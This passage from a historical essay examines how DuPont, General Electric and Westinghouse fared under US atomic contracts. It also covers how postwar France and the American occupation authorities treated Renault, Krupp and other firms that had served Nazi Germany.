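DuPont chose a site on the Savannah River in South Carolina and used heavy water in the reactors, as its engineers had recommended in 1942. But the company had fallen behind during its four years away. Secrecy had kept it from following new research, and the government's reactor school at Oak Ridge admitted only one of the seven employees DuPont proposed. Its engineers had to visit the national laboratories to catch up, though they were no more deferential than before. In January 1951 C. W. J. Wende, a fairly junior DuPont engineer, told Walter Zinn, the head of the laboratory that had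 succeeded Compton's, that the laboratory's experiments were not thorough enough for designing a production plant, and reminded him of the xenon problem.

All five reactors were running by 1955. DuPont had insisted on operating the plant at least at first, and it stayed until Westinghouse took over in the spring of 1989.

### Reputation, knowledge and the antitrust cases

DuPont seems to have protected its reputation. TIME wrote sympathetically about the dollar fee in 1950, and in the *New York Times* Arthur Krock cited the company as one the government had treated unfairly. Neither accused DuPont of profiting from the bomb, though two journalists are thin evidence of public opinion.

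DuPont also gained trained people. By July 1945 Hanford's technical department had about a thousand staff, including 275 engineers and 78 scientists, and DuPont later put several Hanford veterans in senior posts at Savannah River. But it had to take engineers off other work, and it never turned their knowledge into a business. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission asked DuPont to design heavy-water reactors for generating electricity, with one to be running by 1962. Progress was slow, the commission dropped the deadline, and the work ended without a reactor. Johnston puts this down partly to corporate reluctance. DuPont saw a reactor as a plant for making a chemical product, while General Electric saw one as something to sell.

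DuPont's influence was mostly technical. It decided how to build the plants, and its preference for heavy water helped determine the type of reactor at Savannah River. Giving up profit may have improved its bargaining position, because officials had no fee to withhold and the company had little to lose by leaving.

Cooperation brought DuPont no lasting protection from the Justice Department. According to Hagley's *Company Chronology*, the department sued DuPont in 1907, and after the courts ruled against the company in 1911, it had to spin off two new powder companies, Hercules and Atlas. DuPont was in trouble with the department again during the Second World War. The papers on that dispute are in the atomic bomb project's files, which suggests that project officials at least took an interest in it. They may have wanted to keep DuPont's executives out of court while Hanford was under construction,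 but any relief was temporary. By 1950 the government had three antitrust suits pending against the company. Krock found it absurd that officials were trying to break up an organization they depended on in a crisis. In TIME's view, the suits were one reason DuPont had hesitated over Savannah River, since a huge new government project might make the company look even more powerful.

DuPont won one of its cases in 1956, when the Supreme Court found that it had not monopolized the cellophane market. The next year the Court ruled that DuPont's large shareholding in General Motors was illegal, and in 1961 it required the company to give up the shares. DuPont was running Savannah River for a dollar a year at the time, so, as with Alcoa, one part of the government was relying on the company while another took it to court.

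In 1947, five years after accepting Groves's request, DuPont was out of atomic weapons and back in its commercial business, still independent. In 1962, it was running one of the country's two main plutonium sites and had lost its General Motors stake for unrelated reasons. Its weapons work had little effect on its profits or losses between 1942 and 1962.

### Could a smaller firm have done the same?

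DuPont could afford the one-dollar fee because it earned its money elsewhere. The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) lists it among the large military suppliers that mainly made civilian goods. Antitrust law was partly responsible. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Gunpowder Industry*, the 1911 ruling convinced DuPont that explosives could no longer be its main source of growth, so it moved further into chemicals. By the 1940s it had nylon, which Irénée du Pont Jr. called the biggest moneymaker in the company's history.

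A firm that made only reactors could have survived on a contract like Hanford's while the work lasted, because the government would have paid its costs. But its shareholders would have earned nothing, and it would have had no patents to sell afterward. Federal Telegraph, a radio company that depended on naval orders, was short of money within four years of the end of the First World War, even though the Navy had paid it well for its patents. A reactor firm would have needed a real fee in 1942. In 1945 it would have had no other work for its engineers, so leaving Hanford could have meant closing down.

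Other income did not make a company generous, though. DuPont had already made a fortune from the Allies when it held out for better terms in 1917. It was more generous in 1942 mainly because of its experience with the Nye Committee. Nor does having another business guarantee that a firm can leave. Hugo Junkers had a profitable heater company for most of his career, and the German state still took his aircraft works. The US government, by contrast, was willing to let DuPont go and had General Electric ready to replace it. If no other company had wanted Hanford, Patterson might have done more than plead with DuPont to stay.

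## General Electric, Westinghouse and the move from atomic contracts to reactor sales

When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, General Electric (GE) took over the plutonium works and got the use of a government laboratory as part of the deal. Its main competitor, Westinghouse, got the use of another through its work on submarine engines. At the time, neither company could legally own a power reactor. Less than twenty years later, both were selling reactors to electric utilities at fixed prices, and they probably lost about $1 billion on those sales.

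### The state monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission control over fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2021), only the federal government could produce or possess this material, and information about it was secret from the moment it existed. A company could therefore work on power reactors only as the commission's contractor.

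The act's patent section, reprinted in *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585*, barred patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with just compensation. An inventor could still patent something with other uses, but could not enforce the patent against anyone using the invention for those two purposes.

The government had been moving toward this policy since the summer of 1942, when President Franklin Roosevelt ordered officials to control the bomb project through patents as far as they could. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, describes how they did this in its official history (1946). Some early research contracts let a contractor patent and own its inventions, as long as the government could use them for defense. Officials renegotiated these contracts to let the government decide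 who owned each invention, and they backdated the change. Firms that contributed their own expertise usually kept the right to use their inventions outside the atomic field. By the end of 1946, the patent staff had recorded about 5,600 inventions and approved some 2,100 for patent applications.

GE bargained over these terms. In three contracts it insisted on keeping title to any invention that neither controlled the project nor was important to it. The government would own the rest, but GE could use them outside the atomic field and license others to do so. GE later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts, although its own version survived in some production contracts. Unlike DuPont, which had wanted no patent rights at Hanford, GE evidently thought the inventions might be worth something after the war.

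### Knolls, Bettis and Shippingport

In 1946 General Groves extended the operating contracts at all the major sites except Hanford, which DuPont was leaving. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, the Army had put one of Hanford's three worn reactors on standby in March and sharply reduced the power of the other two to make them last longer. Groves had only months to find a new operator, and GE, which had a large electrical business, could have declined the job.

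GE's contract with the government provided for the Knolls laboratory, five miles from the company's main plant at Schenectady, New York. The government would own the laboratory, but GE would build and run it and could use it to develop atomic power. GE took over Hanford in September 1946. Five years later it extended its contract for both sites to June 1956, as Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reported. By then GE was well established as a contractor, but the law still barred it from selling power reactors to utilities.

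Westinghouse's opportunity came from the Navy. In the late 1940s the company began running the government's Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, which developed reactors for a program headed by Captain Hyman Rickover. Bettis's first reactor was for the submarine Nautilus, which sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Water slowed the reactor's neutrons and carried away the heat, and high pressure kept it from boiling. Knolls developed a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for a second submarine, the Seawolf, but the Navy later replaced it with a pressurized-water reactor.

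The commission then had Westinghouse and Rickover's group adapt the pressurized-water design for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began generating electricity in December 1957. The commission owned the reactor, and a local utility, Duquesne Light, owned the generating equipment. Westinghouse could therefore learn to build a power reactor largely at public expense.

GE gained less directly from its laboratory. Its commercial reactors let the water boil inside the reactor, a design that owed more to government experiments at the Argonne laboratory than to the submarine work at Knolls. But GE, too, benefited from public spending. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Innovation Pathway Study* that the commission accounted for about a fifth of all federal research and development spending in the first years after the war. On average, the commission spent about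 40 per cent of its research money on power reactors. By the early 1960s it had settled on reactors that used ordinary water. It had also tried several other types, including sodium-cooled and heavy-water reactors, and GE and Westinghouse did not have to pay for most of the failures.

### The laws of 1954 and 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors under license from the commission, but the government still owned all fissionable material, including the fuel in private reactors. Congress ended the requirement for government ownership in 1964, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

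The new act also allowed private patents on civilian uses of atomic energy, though not on weapons. For the first five years, a period Congress later extended, the commission could require the holder of an important patent to license it to other companies for a royalty. President Dwight Eisenhower had asked for compulsory licensing because only a few companies had been able to learn the technology as government contractors, and he did not want them to build a patent monopoly.

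The danger of a serious accident remained an obstacle. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and claims above that could ruin a utility or manufacturer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance. The government promised to pay the next $500 million of claims, and the law capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. The law protected suppliers such as GE and Westinghouse as well as the utilities.

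AIER (2026), a free-market institute, calls the act "instrumental" in creating the industry. The act's value as a subsidy is hard to measure because it depends on how likely a catastrophic accident is. Gillespie and colleagues report estimates that by 2005 the subsidy had been worth at least as much as the commission's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972, but they stress how uncertain the figures are.

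The contractors' influence on these laws was uneven. The 1946 act gave them almost nothing that a company hoping to sell reactors would want. The 1954 act allowed private ownership, but *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* attributes the move toward private industry particularly to advocates in Congress. Compulsory licensing also suggests that GE and Westinghouse did not dictate the terms, since it mainly helped companies that had started later.

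The companies probably had more influence over Price-Anderson. A researcher on a 1996 study critical of nuclear power said that even the boldest private investors had wanted subsidized insurance and a limit on liability, the Las Vegas Sun reported. The government could not force a company to risk its own money on a reactor, so if Congress wanted private power stations, it had to offer terms the companies would accept. But members of Congress wanted the stations for their own reasons, so the companies did not need to persuade them that the stations were worth building.

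### The fixed-price plants

Private ownership did not immediately create a market for reactors. From 1955 to 1961 the commission helped utilities pay for small demonstration reactors, but their electricity cost too much. Larger reactors were expected to cost less per unit of capacity, but utilities would not risk building them. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) records no reactor orders in 1960 and one in each of the next two years. In 1962 the Joint Committee set aside $20 million to help pay for larger plants.

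Westinghouse won the two orders that used this subsidy, Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre in California. It sold both as turnkey plants, meaning the supplier designed and built the whole plant, got it licensed and handed it over ready to run, usually at a fixed price. After the subsidy, the plants cost the utilities about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $110 to $160 for a coal plant.

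In December 1963 GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt, with no subsidy. Because uranium fuel was cheaper than coal, this was the first American reactor that a utility bought purely to save money. Westinghouse had to offer similar prices. By mid-1966 the two companies had sold thirteen reactors on turnkey terms, including the two subsidized ones, though Gillespie and colleagues count fourteen.

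Montgomery and Quirk estimated the losses by comparing what the utilities reported paying with a government cost model:

| Maker | Reactors | Utilities' reported cost | Maker's estimated cost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 7 | $773 million | $1,381 million | $608 million |
| Westinghouse | 6 | $478 million | $949 million | $471 million |

On these figures, the utilities paid just over half of what their reactors cost to build. Montgomery and Quirk call the estimates educated guesses at best, since the firm that built the model had often been wrong about costs. But they cite letters, gathered by another researcher, in which executives of both companies put the combined loss at about $1 billion.

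GE's engineers reportedly expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but hoped that experience would lower their costs enough to break even after three plants. Many observers have therefore seen the fixed prices as a loss leader, a product sold below cost to attract customers. Montgomery and Quirk think this view credits the companies with too much foresight. Westinghouse blamed its overruns on rising wages, falling productivity, licensing costs and the environmental movement, all of which became serious only after the companies had stopped offering fixed prices. Labor costs, which had been rising by about 5 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent a year from 1967.

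The companies' account of the timing is not entirely convincing. GE announced in June 1966 that it would no longer sell complete plants at a fixed price in the United States. In its annual report, issued in 1967, it said that earlier commitments to win over customers "continue to affect earnings," which suggests that it was already losing money before the worst of the wage increases. The companies probably intended to take a small loss but lost much more than they had planned.

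### Orders without fixed prices

The low prices attracted customers. Utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, mostly under ordinary contracts that left them responsible for any overruns. They based their cost estimates on turnkey prices, which did not reflect the real cost of a reactor. According to Gillespie and colleagues, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, the output of about seventy large reactors, before the first full-scale commercial plants were running.

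Utilities could bear this risk better than the manufacturers. State regulators set utilities' rates and allowed them a return on their investment, so an expensive plant could raise their permitted profits. AIER calls this a de facto insurance policy for experimental technology. Electricity customers therefore paid some of the costs on later plants that GE and Westinghouse had absorbed on the early ones.

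New plants cost about $150 per kilowatt to build around 1970 and $560 in 1976. The earlier figure understates the actual cost because it reflects turnkey prices, but costs still rose much faster than inflation. Montgomery and Quirk blame the increases before 1970 mainly on the commission's backlog of applications and late deliveries of heavy steel reactor vessels. They attribute the later increases more to environmental reviews and stricter safety rules, many of which opponents had won through the licensing process.

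The reactor market collapsed in the mid-1970s. Utilities ordered 33 reactors in 1974 but only 4 in 1975 and 3 in 1976, and they canceled 16 orders in those last two years. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* points out that this happened well before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The accident did not cause the collapse, though it made a recovery less likely.

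### Companies with less early access

Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, which made boilers for power stations, were the other two major reactor manufacturers. Neither had run a government reactor laboratory like Knolls or Bettis, though Babcock & Wilcox had some early government work. In 1955 it began building a plant in Virginia that supplied fuel for nuclear submarines, according to Facing South's *Power Equipment Moves South*.

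Two other companies also sold reactors, but GE and Westinghouse had most of the market. They had supplied about four-fifths of the 104 reactors operating in the United States in the early 2000s. This is only a rough guide to their share of orders, because utilities canceled so many plants. Gillespie and colleagues found that plants from all four makers cost about the same per unit of capacity, and that no maker gained a detectable advantage from choosing a boiling-water or pressurized-water design. They credit the fixed-price contracts with making GE and Westinghouse the leaders.

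The boilermakers avoided the losses on those thirteen plants. They also benefited from the demand the plants created, since utilities that had decided to buy reactors could choose among four suppliers. But the collapse hit them too, and Babcock & Wilcox had the added misfortune of supplying the reactor at Three Mile Island.

Union Carbide had as much early access as GE but never became a reactor manufacturer. During the war it operated the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the useful form of uranium by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014) puts the plant's construction cost at $512 million. A Union Carbide subsidiary also bought uranium ore for the Manhattan Project. The company kept running government plants at Oak Ridge until 1984.

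Union Carbide's experience was harder to sell. The 1954 act created private customers for reactors, but the government kept its uranium separation plants. Under *42 USC 2061*, it still owns all facilities for producing fissionable material except licensed plants, some research facilities and a few others. Union Carbide knew how to run K-25, but the government was therefore the only likely customer for that knowledge in the United States. As a chemical company, Union Carbide also had no established business selling generating equipment to utilities.

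GE and Westinghouse already dominated the power equipment business, and Facing South notes that they took control of the reactor market as they had earlier equipment markets. This makes it difficult to credit their success to the government contracts. They already had the engineers and money to qualify for those contracts, and they could absorb losses on reactors that would have bankrupted a smaller firm. The boilermakers had less early access to atomic work but still sold reactors because they too had utilities as customers. Union Carbide had that access but lacked those customers. An existing electrical business was probably more important than early government work, although Westinghouse would have found it much harder to develop its design without Bettis and Shippingport.

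### Profit or position

In 1966, twenty years after taking over Hanford, GE was one of the two leading reactor manufacturers in the United States. It was still independent and could sell to private customers as well as to the government, but it was losing money on its first big orders. Westinghouse was in much the same position about twenty years after it began its naval work.

It is unclear whether GE and Westinghouse made back the $1.1 billion. Montgomery and Quirk's figures show 199 orders from 1967 to 1974 and 23 cancellations. If the two companies won four-fifths of the remaining 176, they needed an average profit of about $8 million on each to recover the money, before counting interest and later cancellations. They could have earned some of that profit while building plants they had already sold. In July 1976 utilities had 134 reactors in licensing, construction or testing, but about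 half were still waiting for construction permits.

RAND's 1977 report *Development and Commercialization of the Light Water Reactor, 1946-1976* described the commercial success of the water-cooled reactor as uncertain. By 1984, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, reactor manufacturers had to plan for no new orders for three to five years and perhaps very few for another five or more. They could still sell fuel and maintenance to existing plants, and GE and Westinghouse had other large businesses to fall back on.

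The early atomic contracts clearly gave General Electric and Westinghouse trained staff, publicly funded research and a lead in a market that did not yet exist. The evidence that the contracts brought profit is much weaker. Both companies had to spend heavily to turn these advantages into sales, and they had less than ten years in which to recover the money.

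## Renault, Krupp and the punishment of firms that had served Germany

European companies that had supplied Nazi Germany had to answer to its enemies after the war, whereas General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors under the same constitutional government that had first hired them for atomic work. In January 1945 the French state took Louis Renault's car company from his family, although no court had convicted him. In 1948 American judges sentenced Alfried Krupp, who owned Germany's best-known steel and arms business, to prison and the loss of all his property. An American official returned the property two and a half years later.

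These cases differ morally from those of AT&T, DuPont or Marcel Bloch. France punished Renault for aiding an enemy that occupied the country, and the judges punished Krupp for plunder and slave labor. The two cases show what can happen to a firm when the government it has served loses power. They are not evidence that early cooperation with one's own government is a mistake, because neither firm was punished simply for cooperating with a government.

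### Louis Renault under the occupation

When Germany invaded France in 1940, Louis Renault was in the United States, where his government had sent him to ask for tanks. He returned after the armistice to find that German officials wanted his main factory at Billancourt, on the edge of Paris, to make vehicles for their army. If he refused, they could run the factory themselves or move its machines and workers to Germany. According to one biographer, he said it was better to give them the butter than to let them take the cows.

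Louis Renault refused to make tanks but agreed to make trucks, and people from the German car maker Daimler-Benz took key positions in his factories, according to Best Selling Cars Blog. The blog reports that the company delivered 32,887 vehicles to the Germans and 1,697 to French customers, so about 95 per cent went to the occupiers. Other counts of the German deliveries are slightly higher.

Historians have struggled to say how guilty Louis Renault was. Patrick Fridenson, who wrote a book about the company, said in *To Restore Reputation of a Renault Founder, Family Goes to Court* (Jolly and Saltmarsh, 2011) that this was extremely difficult to judge because Renault risked losing everything if he resisted. Monika Ostler Riess studied French and German records and found no evidence that he had collaborated more than other industrialists. His defenders also describe sabotage at his works,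 such as oil dipsticks marked low so that engines would run dry and seize. Critics reply that workers, not management, organized the slowdowns.

In late 1942 Louis Renault developed aphasia and could no longer speak or write, so his directors must have made many of the decisions after that. In 1949, four years after the state took ownership of the company, its wartime director obtained a judgment that neither he nor the factory had collaborated.

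### The ordinance of January 1945

Renault gave himself up about three weeks after the liberation of Paris, on condition that he would stay out of jail until prosecutors indicted him. The police arrested him anyway in late September 1944. He denied that his firm had received $120 million from the Germans, and said he had kept it running at the request of the Vichy government, to protect its equipment and save its workers from deportation. He died on 24 October, still awaiting trial. The official cause was kidney failure. Nobody performed an autopsy, and his widow later claimed that guards had beaten him.

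General Charles de Gaulle's provisional government had already seized Renault's factories. Its information minister said in October that this was not a confiscation, only a way to restart production, and that a commission would examine the books later. Within about three months the government made the seizure permanent.

The ordinance of 16 January 1945 dissolved the company and transferred its assets and debts to the state. The state also took Renault's shares in other firms, which made it the main shareholder in the businesses connected to the car company, according to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament. It paid nothing to his widow and son, who held about 95 per cent of the car company's shares, but compensated the other shareholders.

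The ordinance's preamble first cited the attitude of the company's managers toward the invader and Renault's death just when he was due to account for his actions in court. It then gave industrial reasons, which Brun (1969) reprints in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales*. The government said that French car makers had been unable to agree among themselves before the war and had let their equipment age. It said the state would use Renault to lead the industry's modernization, and would answer the wishes of the Resistance and the working class.

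The jurist Bernard Chenot objected that there were "a thousand ways to punish Louis Renault" and that none of them required the state to become a car dealer. The objection has some force, since a fine or a prosecution of the directors would have punished wartime conduct without changing who owned the factories. But the state also wanted the factories for their own sake, as the preamble openly stated.

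Renault did very well as a nationalized business. Ministers appointed its president, but he chose the models, set the pace of production and decided on investment much like the head of a private company. The firm was profitable by 1948, and until 1960 the state and the employees shared the profits equally. The state put in no new capital until 1963, though war-damage payments and loans helped to rebuild the works. Brun records 21,000 employees in 1945, when the firm built only 12,033 commercial vehicles. In 1969 it had more than 80,000 employees, built over a million vehicles and accounted for 42 per cent of French production.

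The conference paper *Nationalization as a prelude to reinvention* uses Renault to question the common view that French state companies were bureaucratic and indifferent to profit. Renault is a good test because, unlike the railways or the coal mines, it had to compete for customers. The firm's success also contrasts with what happened to its owners more sharply than in any other case in these decades. About five years after the confiscation, and still after twenty, the company was profitable and the family had no part in it.

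### Gnome et Rhône, Berliet and Peugeot

Most French companies that had worked for Germany stayed in private hands. The usual penalty was financial, and figures from the Académie de Rennes show 123,000 citations before the committees that confiscated illicit profits. Four large manufacturers fared as follows:

| Firm | What the authorities did | What happened to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Renault | Confiscated it in January 1945 | The family received nothing for its shares; other shareholders received compensation |
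| Gnome et Rhône | Nationalized it in May 1945 | Shareholders received compensation |
| Berliet | Took it over in September 1944 | The family got it back in 1949 |
| Peugeot | Left it private | The family kept control |

Gnome et Rhône, the aircraft engine maker that Pierre Cot had been unable to afford in 1936, built engines for German warplanes during the occupation, so its managers had as much to answer for as Renault's. But its shares were widely held, and its prewar president, Paul-Louis Weiller, had lost his position under Vichy and fled abroad. The company had no equivalent of Louis Renault, who was both the main owner and the public face of collaboration. The state paid the shareholders and turned the company into the state engine maker SNECMA. It probably took over the company because it was useful, since France wanted its own air force again and the government had tried to gain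 influence over the company long before the war.

Marius Berliet, a truck maker in Lyon, supplied the Germans with 2,330 trucks, about a fourteenth of Renault's figure, though his company was also much smaller. Yves Farge, the new government's commissioner in the region, requisitioned the works in September 1944, and for several years managers and workers' representatives ran it together. In 1946 a court sentenced Berliet, who refused to recognize the proceedings, to two years in prison and the confiscation of his property. In 1949, the year he died, the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, ruled against the state's control of the company, and his family recovered it.

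The degree of guilt does not seem to have decided what happened, since Berliet's family got the company back even though a court had convicted him, while Renault's family got nothing even though no court had convicted him. The legal form of each taking explains much of the difference. Officials had taken Berliet's works by administrative orders, which an administrative court could annul, but the government had taken Renault's by an ordinance with the force of law, which such a court could not overturn. Politics probably mattered too. In January 1945 the Communists were in the government, and Billancourt was the most famous factory in the French labor movement. By 1949 the Communists had been out of office for two years and the purge of collaborators was winding down.

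The American historian Robert Paxton suggested that the Renault family might also have recovered its factories if Louis Renault had lived longer. That is plausible, but a court could have convicted or acquitted Renault, and an acquittal would not have repealed the ordinance.

Peugeot had the best evidence in its favor. Its factory at Sochaux, near the Swiss border, also worked for the Germans. In July 1943 British bombers tried to destroy it but mostly hit the town, killing more than a hundred people. Harry Rée, a British agent in the area, then proposed sabotage instead of another raid. Rodolphe Peugeot, a member of the owning family, agreed and helped him reach people inside the factory. In November saboteurs wrecked important machinery there. The Germans later arrested and deported several of the company's managers.

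After the war, Peugeot could cite an owner's decision to damage his own factory, and a British officer could confirm it. Any similar sabotage at Renault was harder to prove and harder to credit to the owner. Peugeot's factory at Sochaux had delivered vehicles and parts to Germany through most of the occupation, but the sabotage gave the new government a reason to overlook those deliveries. Sochaux also had less political significance than Renault's factory at Billancourt.

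No single factor explains how all four firms were treated. Usefulness explains why the state wanted Gnome et Rhône and part of why it wanted Renault, but it would equally have justified taking Peugeot. Evidence of resistance helps to explain why Peugeot stayed private, though Berliet's family recovered its company without such evidence. Renault, which was treated most harshly, had a notorious owner, the factory the unions most wanted and the earliest case. In the 1970s the nationalized Renault bought Berliet and merged it into its own truck business.

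### The heirs in court

Renault's son, Jean-Louis, asked the state for a symbolic one franc in damages. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 21 novembre 2012* (2012) summarizes what followed. In 1959 an administrative court found that the four-year limit for claims against the state had expired. It added that the ordinance had the force of law and that an administrative court could not judge whether it was constitutional. The Conseil d'Etat upheld this decision in 1961. In 1967 Jean-Louis received some compensation, but only for personal property unconnected with the business.

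In 2010 France began letting people challenge the constitutionality of existing laws during a lawsuit. Seven of Louis Renault's grandchildren sued the following year, and historians resumed their argument about French industry's part in the war, as Worldcrunch's *Renault Heirs Sue France For Forced Nationalization, Stir Questions About Nazi Ties* describes. The family's lawyer told The Times (Sage, 2011) that no other company had been treated this way, not even those whose managers the courts had found guilty. The lawyer was right about the absence of payment, though Gnome et Rhône's shareholders had also lost their company. The heirs asked for one euro for moral harm and wanted an expert to assess their financial loss, which their lawyers thought might exceed €100 million.

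Ordinary French courts can hear a claim against the administration if officials have acted entirely outside the law. The heirs argued that officials had done so in 1945. The Cour d'appel de Paris held that the officials had carried out an ordinance with the force of law, so the ordinary courts could not hear the case. For the same reason, it declined to rule on the constitutional question. It also ordered the heirs to pay the state €10,000 in costs. Esprit de Résistance (2012), an association that had joined the case to oppose compensation, welcomed the ruling and pointed to the considerable personal property the family had inherited.

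The heirs went to the administrative courts and lost three more times. The last decision was the Conseil d'Etat's *Mme A... et autres* (2016). The judges held that any debt had arisen in 1945 and had lapsed four years later, under a law passed in December 1945. The heirs objected that nobody could have challenged the ordinance's constitutionality within those four years, because no procedure for doing so existed. The court refused to reopen the deadline. It also refused to review the deadline under the Constitution of 1958, because the deadline had passed before that constitution came into force.

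The heirs therefore lost on jurisdiction and timing. The French courts never decided whether the confiscation was just or whether Louis Renault was guilty of what the ordinance implied.

### Krupp at Nuremberg

Krupp had supplied German armies for generations, and the family supported Hitler's government once it was in power. In November 1943 Hitler signed a decree, the *Lex Krupp*, that transferred the company from Bertha Krupp to her son Alfried as sole owner. Krupp received this favor while other arms makers struggled for raw materials and official support, and several aircraft makers lost control of their companies. The decree later worked against Alfried, because a court that took his property would also take the firm.

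An American military tribunal tried Alfried Krupp and eleven of his executives from December 1947 to July 1948. His father, Gustav, who had run the company until 1943, was too ill to stand trial. *United States v Krupp* (1948) describes the first three of the four counts as planning and waging aggressive war, plunder, and crimes involving prisoners of war and slave labor. The fourth alleged a conspiracy. After hearing the prosecution's case, the judges dismissed the aggressive war and conspiracy counts for lack of evidence, so Krupp was not imprisoned for making weapons for Hitler.

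The plunder charge concerned property in occupied countries. For example, the firm had acquired a French tractor factory that the authorities had taken from its Jewish owners, and had shipped machinery to Germany from France and the Netherlands. Judge William Wilkins thought the tribunal should also have convicted over the Berndorfer metal works in Austria. Krupp had tried to buy the works for years, but the owners rejected every offer until German troops marched into Austria in March 1938.

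The slave labor charge was more serious. Krupp used tens of thousands of foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates, many of them underfed and exposed to air raids without proper shelter. It had a factory at Auschwitz, and in 1944 it brought some 500 Jewish women from the camps to Essen.

The defendants pleaded national emergency, superior orders and necessity (*In re Krupp and Others*, 1953). To plead necessity is to claim that breaking the law was the only way to avoid a grave and immediate harm. The state had set Krupp's production quotas and controlled the supply of workers, so the executives argued that they would have lost the plant, or been sent to a camp themselves, if they had refused to use forced labor.

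The judges rejected the defendants' claim that they had acted under threat, for two reasons. First, a threat excuses a crime only if it overcomes the person's own will, and the evidence showed that Krupp's managers had wanted the same thing as the government. They had sought out camp prisoners instead of waiting for officials to impose them. Second, on the evidence, if they had refused, Krupp would probably have lost control of his plant and his executives would have lost their jobs, which could not justify what they did to the workers. The judges added that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the people they had exposed to hunger and bombing.

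A different panel had taken a more lenient view a few months earlier. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records that Friedrich Flick and five associates stood trial from April to December 1947. On the slave labor charge, the judges accepted the defense of necessity for four of the six, because the state had imposed both the quotas and the workers. They convicted Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss, who had sought a larger order for freight cars and Russian prisoners to build them. In the trial of the chemical company IG Farben, the defendants also blamed compulsory production quotas. That tribunal convicted men who had taken the initiative in using prisoners at Auschwitz and acquitted others who had gone along with the state's program.

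The three panels differed less in their reasoning than in their verdicts. Each asked whether an executive had pushed for forced labor or merely accepted it, although the Krupp judges required him to have faced greater danger before excusing him. Ewald Löser, Krupp's former finance director, had been part of the plot to overthrow Hitler but still received seven years in prison. The judges did not accept his opposition to the regime as an excuse for how the company had used its workers while he was on the board.

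The tribunal in the Krupp case convicted eleven of the twelve defendants. It sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years in prison and ordered him to forfeit all his property. Friedrich Flick, who was tried separately, received seven years but kept his property. The judges in his case had said they had no jurisdiction over his prewar purchases from the Petschek family. Thirteen IG Farben executives received sentences of up to eight years, and the Allies broke up the company, mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst.

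### Clemency and the unsold steelworks

John McCloy, the US High Commissioner for Germany, reviewed the Nuremberg sentences and announced his decisions on 31 January 1951. He reduced Krupp's sentence to time served and canceled the forfeiture of his property. McCloy found nothing in Krupp's personal guilt that set him apart from the other industrialists, none of whom had lost their property, and considered confiscation foreign to American practice.

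McCloy's point about unequal treatment was reasonable, though he could have addressed it by taking less of Krupp's property. Critics saw a political motive. The Korean War had begun the previous June, and the United States wanted West Germany's industry and eventually its soldiers on its side. McCloy denied that this had influenced him. The timing makes his denial hard to accept completely, but he also upheld several death sentences despite strong German protests, so he was not simply giving Germans what they wanted.

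The Allies also planned to reduce Krupp's power by breaking up the concentrated ownership of coal and steel in the Ruhr. In March 1953 Alfried Krupp agreed to sell his coal mines and steelworks within five years and to stay out of both industries. He would receive the proceeds and keep the engineering and shipbuilding businesses. This forced sale was much gentler than the forfeiture it replaced.

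Krupp carried out only part of the agreement. He sold some mines but said that no acceptable buyer had come forward for the large steelworks at Rheinhausen. The West German government supported him, and the Western powers repeatedly extended the deadline. Meanwhile, he gained control of another big steelmaker, the Bochumer Verein, which left him with more steel capacity than when he signed. The Allies eventually let the obligation lapse. They could have enforced the sale in 1953, when they still had occupation powers, but by 1958 West Germany was a sovereign ally and enforcement would have meant a dispute with its government.

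The firm's former prisoners received much less. In 1959 Krupp agreed to pay up to 10 million marks to Jewish survivors who had been forced to work for it. More people claimed than expected, so each received less than planned. The thousands of non-Jewish forced workers received nothing under the agreement.

In 1953, five years after his conviction, Alfried Krupp was again one of the richest men in Europe. He lost control in 1967 for commercial reasons. The company had borrowed heavily to finance exports, and when the banks became nervous, the government guaranteed new credit on condition that the family firm become a corporation. Krupp died that July. His son had given up the inheritance, and ownership passed to a foundation.

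### Dependence on one regime

Before 1940 Renault did not depend on Germany, and most of his customers were French motorists. Within months of the occupation, the German army was almost his only customer. Selling mainly to civilians had given DuPont the freedom to leave Hanford, but it did not protect Renault from the Germans or from the government that followed them. He agreed to work for the Germans, and his family lost the whole company in 1945. If he had refused, he would probably have lost control of the factory in 1940, but he would have had a stronger claim after the war. Bloch, who had refused, was able to start again with the factories that his staff had tried to save.

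A government's orders and promises also lose much of their value when it falls. DuPont could rely on the United States to cover any losses under the Hanford contract because the US government was still there to pay them. Krupp's record of official production orders did not excuse him, and the decree he had from Hitler increased what he could lose.

The later leniency had little to do with anything the owners had done in the meantime. Berliet's family benefited from a court ruling four years after the liberation, and Krupp from a review by an official whose country now needed West Germany. All the convicted industrialists were free by the end of 1951. The delay helped owners who lived long enough and whose property a court or official could still return. Renault had died, and his property could no longer be returned in this way.

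All of this followed a world war and the destruction of two regimes, so it is a poor guide to what happens to firms after an ordinary change of government. When La Chambre succeeded Cot at the French Air Ministry in 1938, Bloch lost a friendly minister but kept his post, his salary and his design fees.

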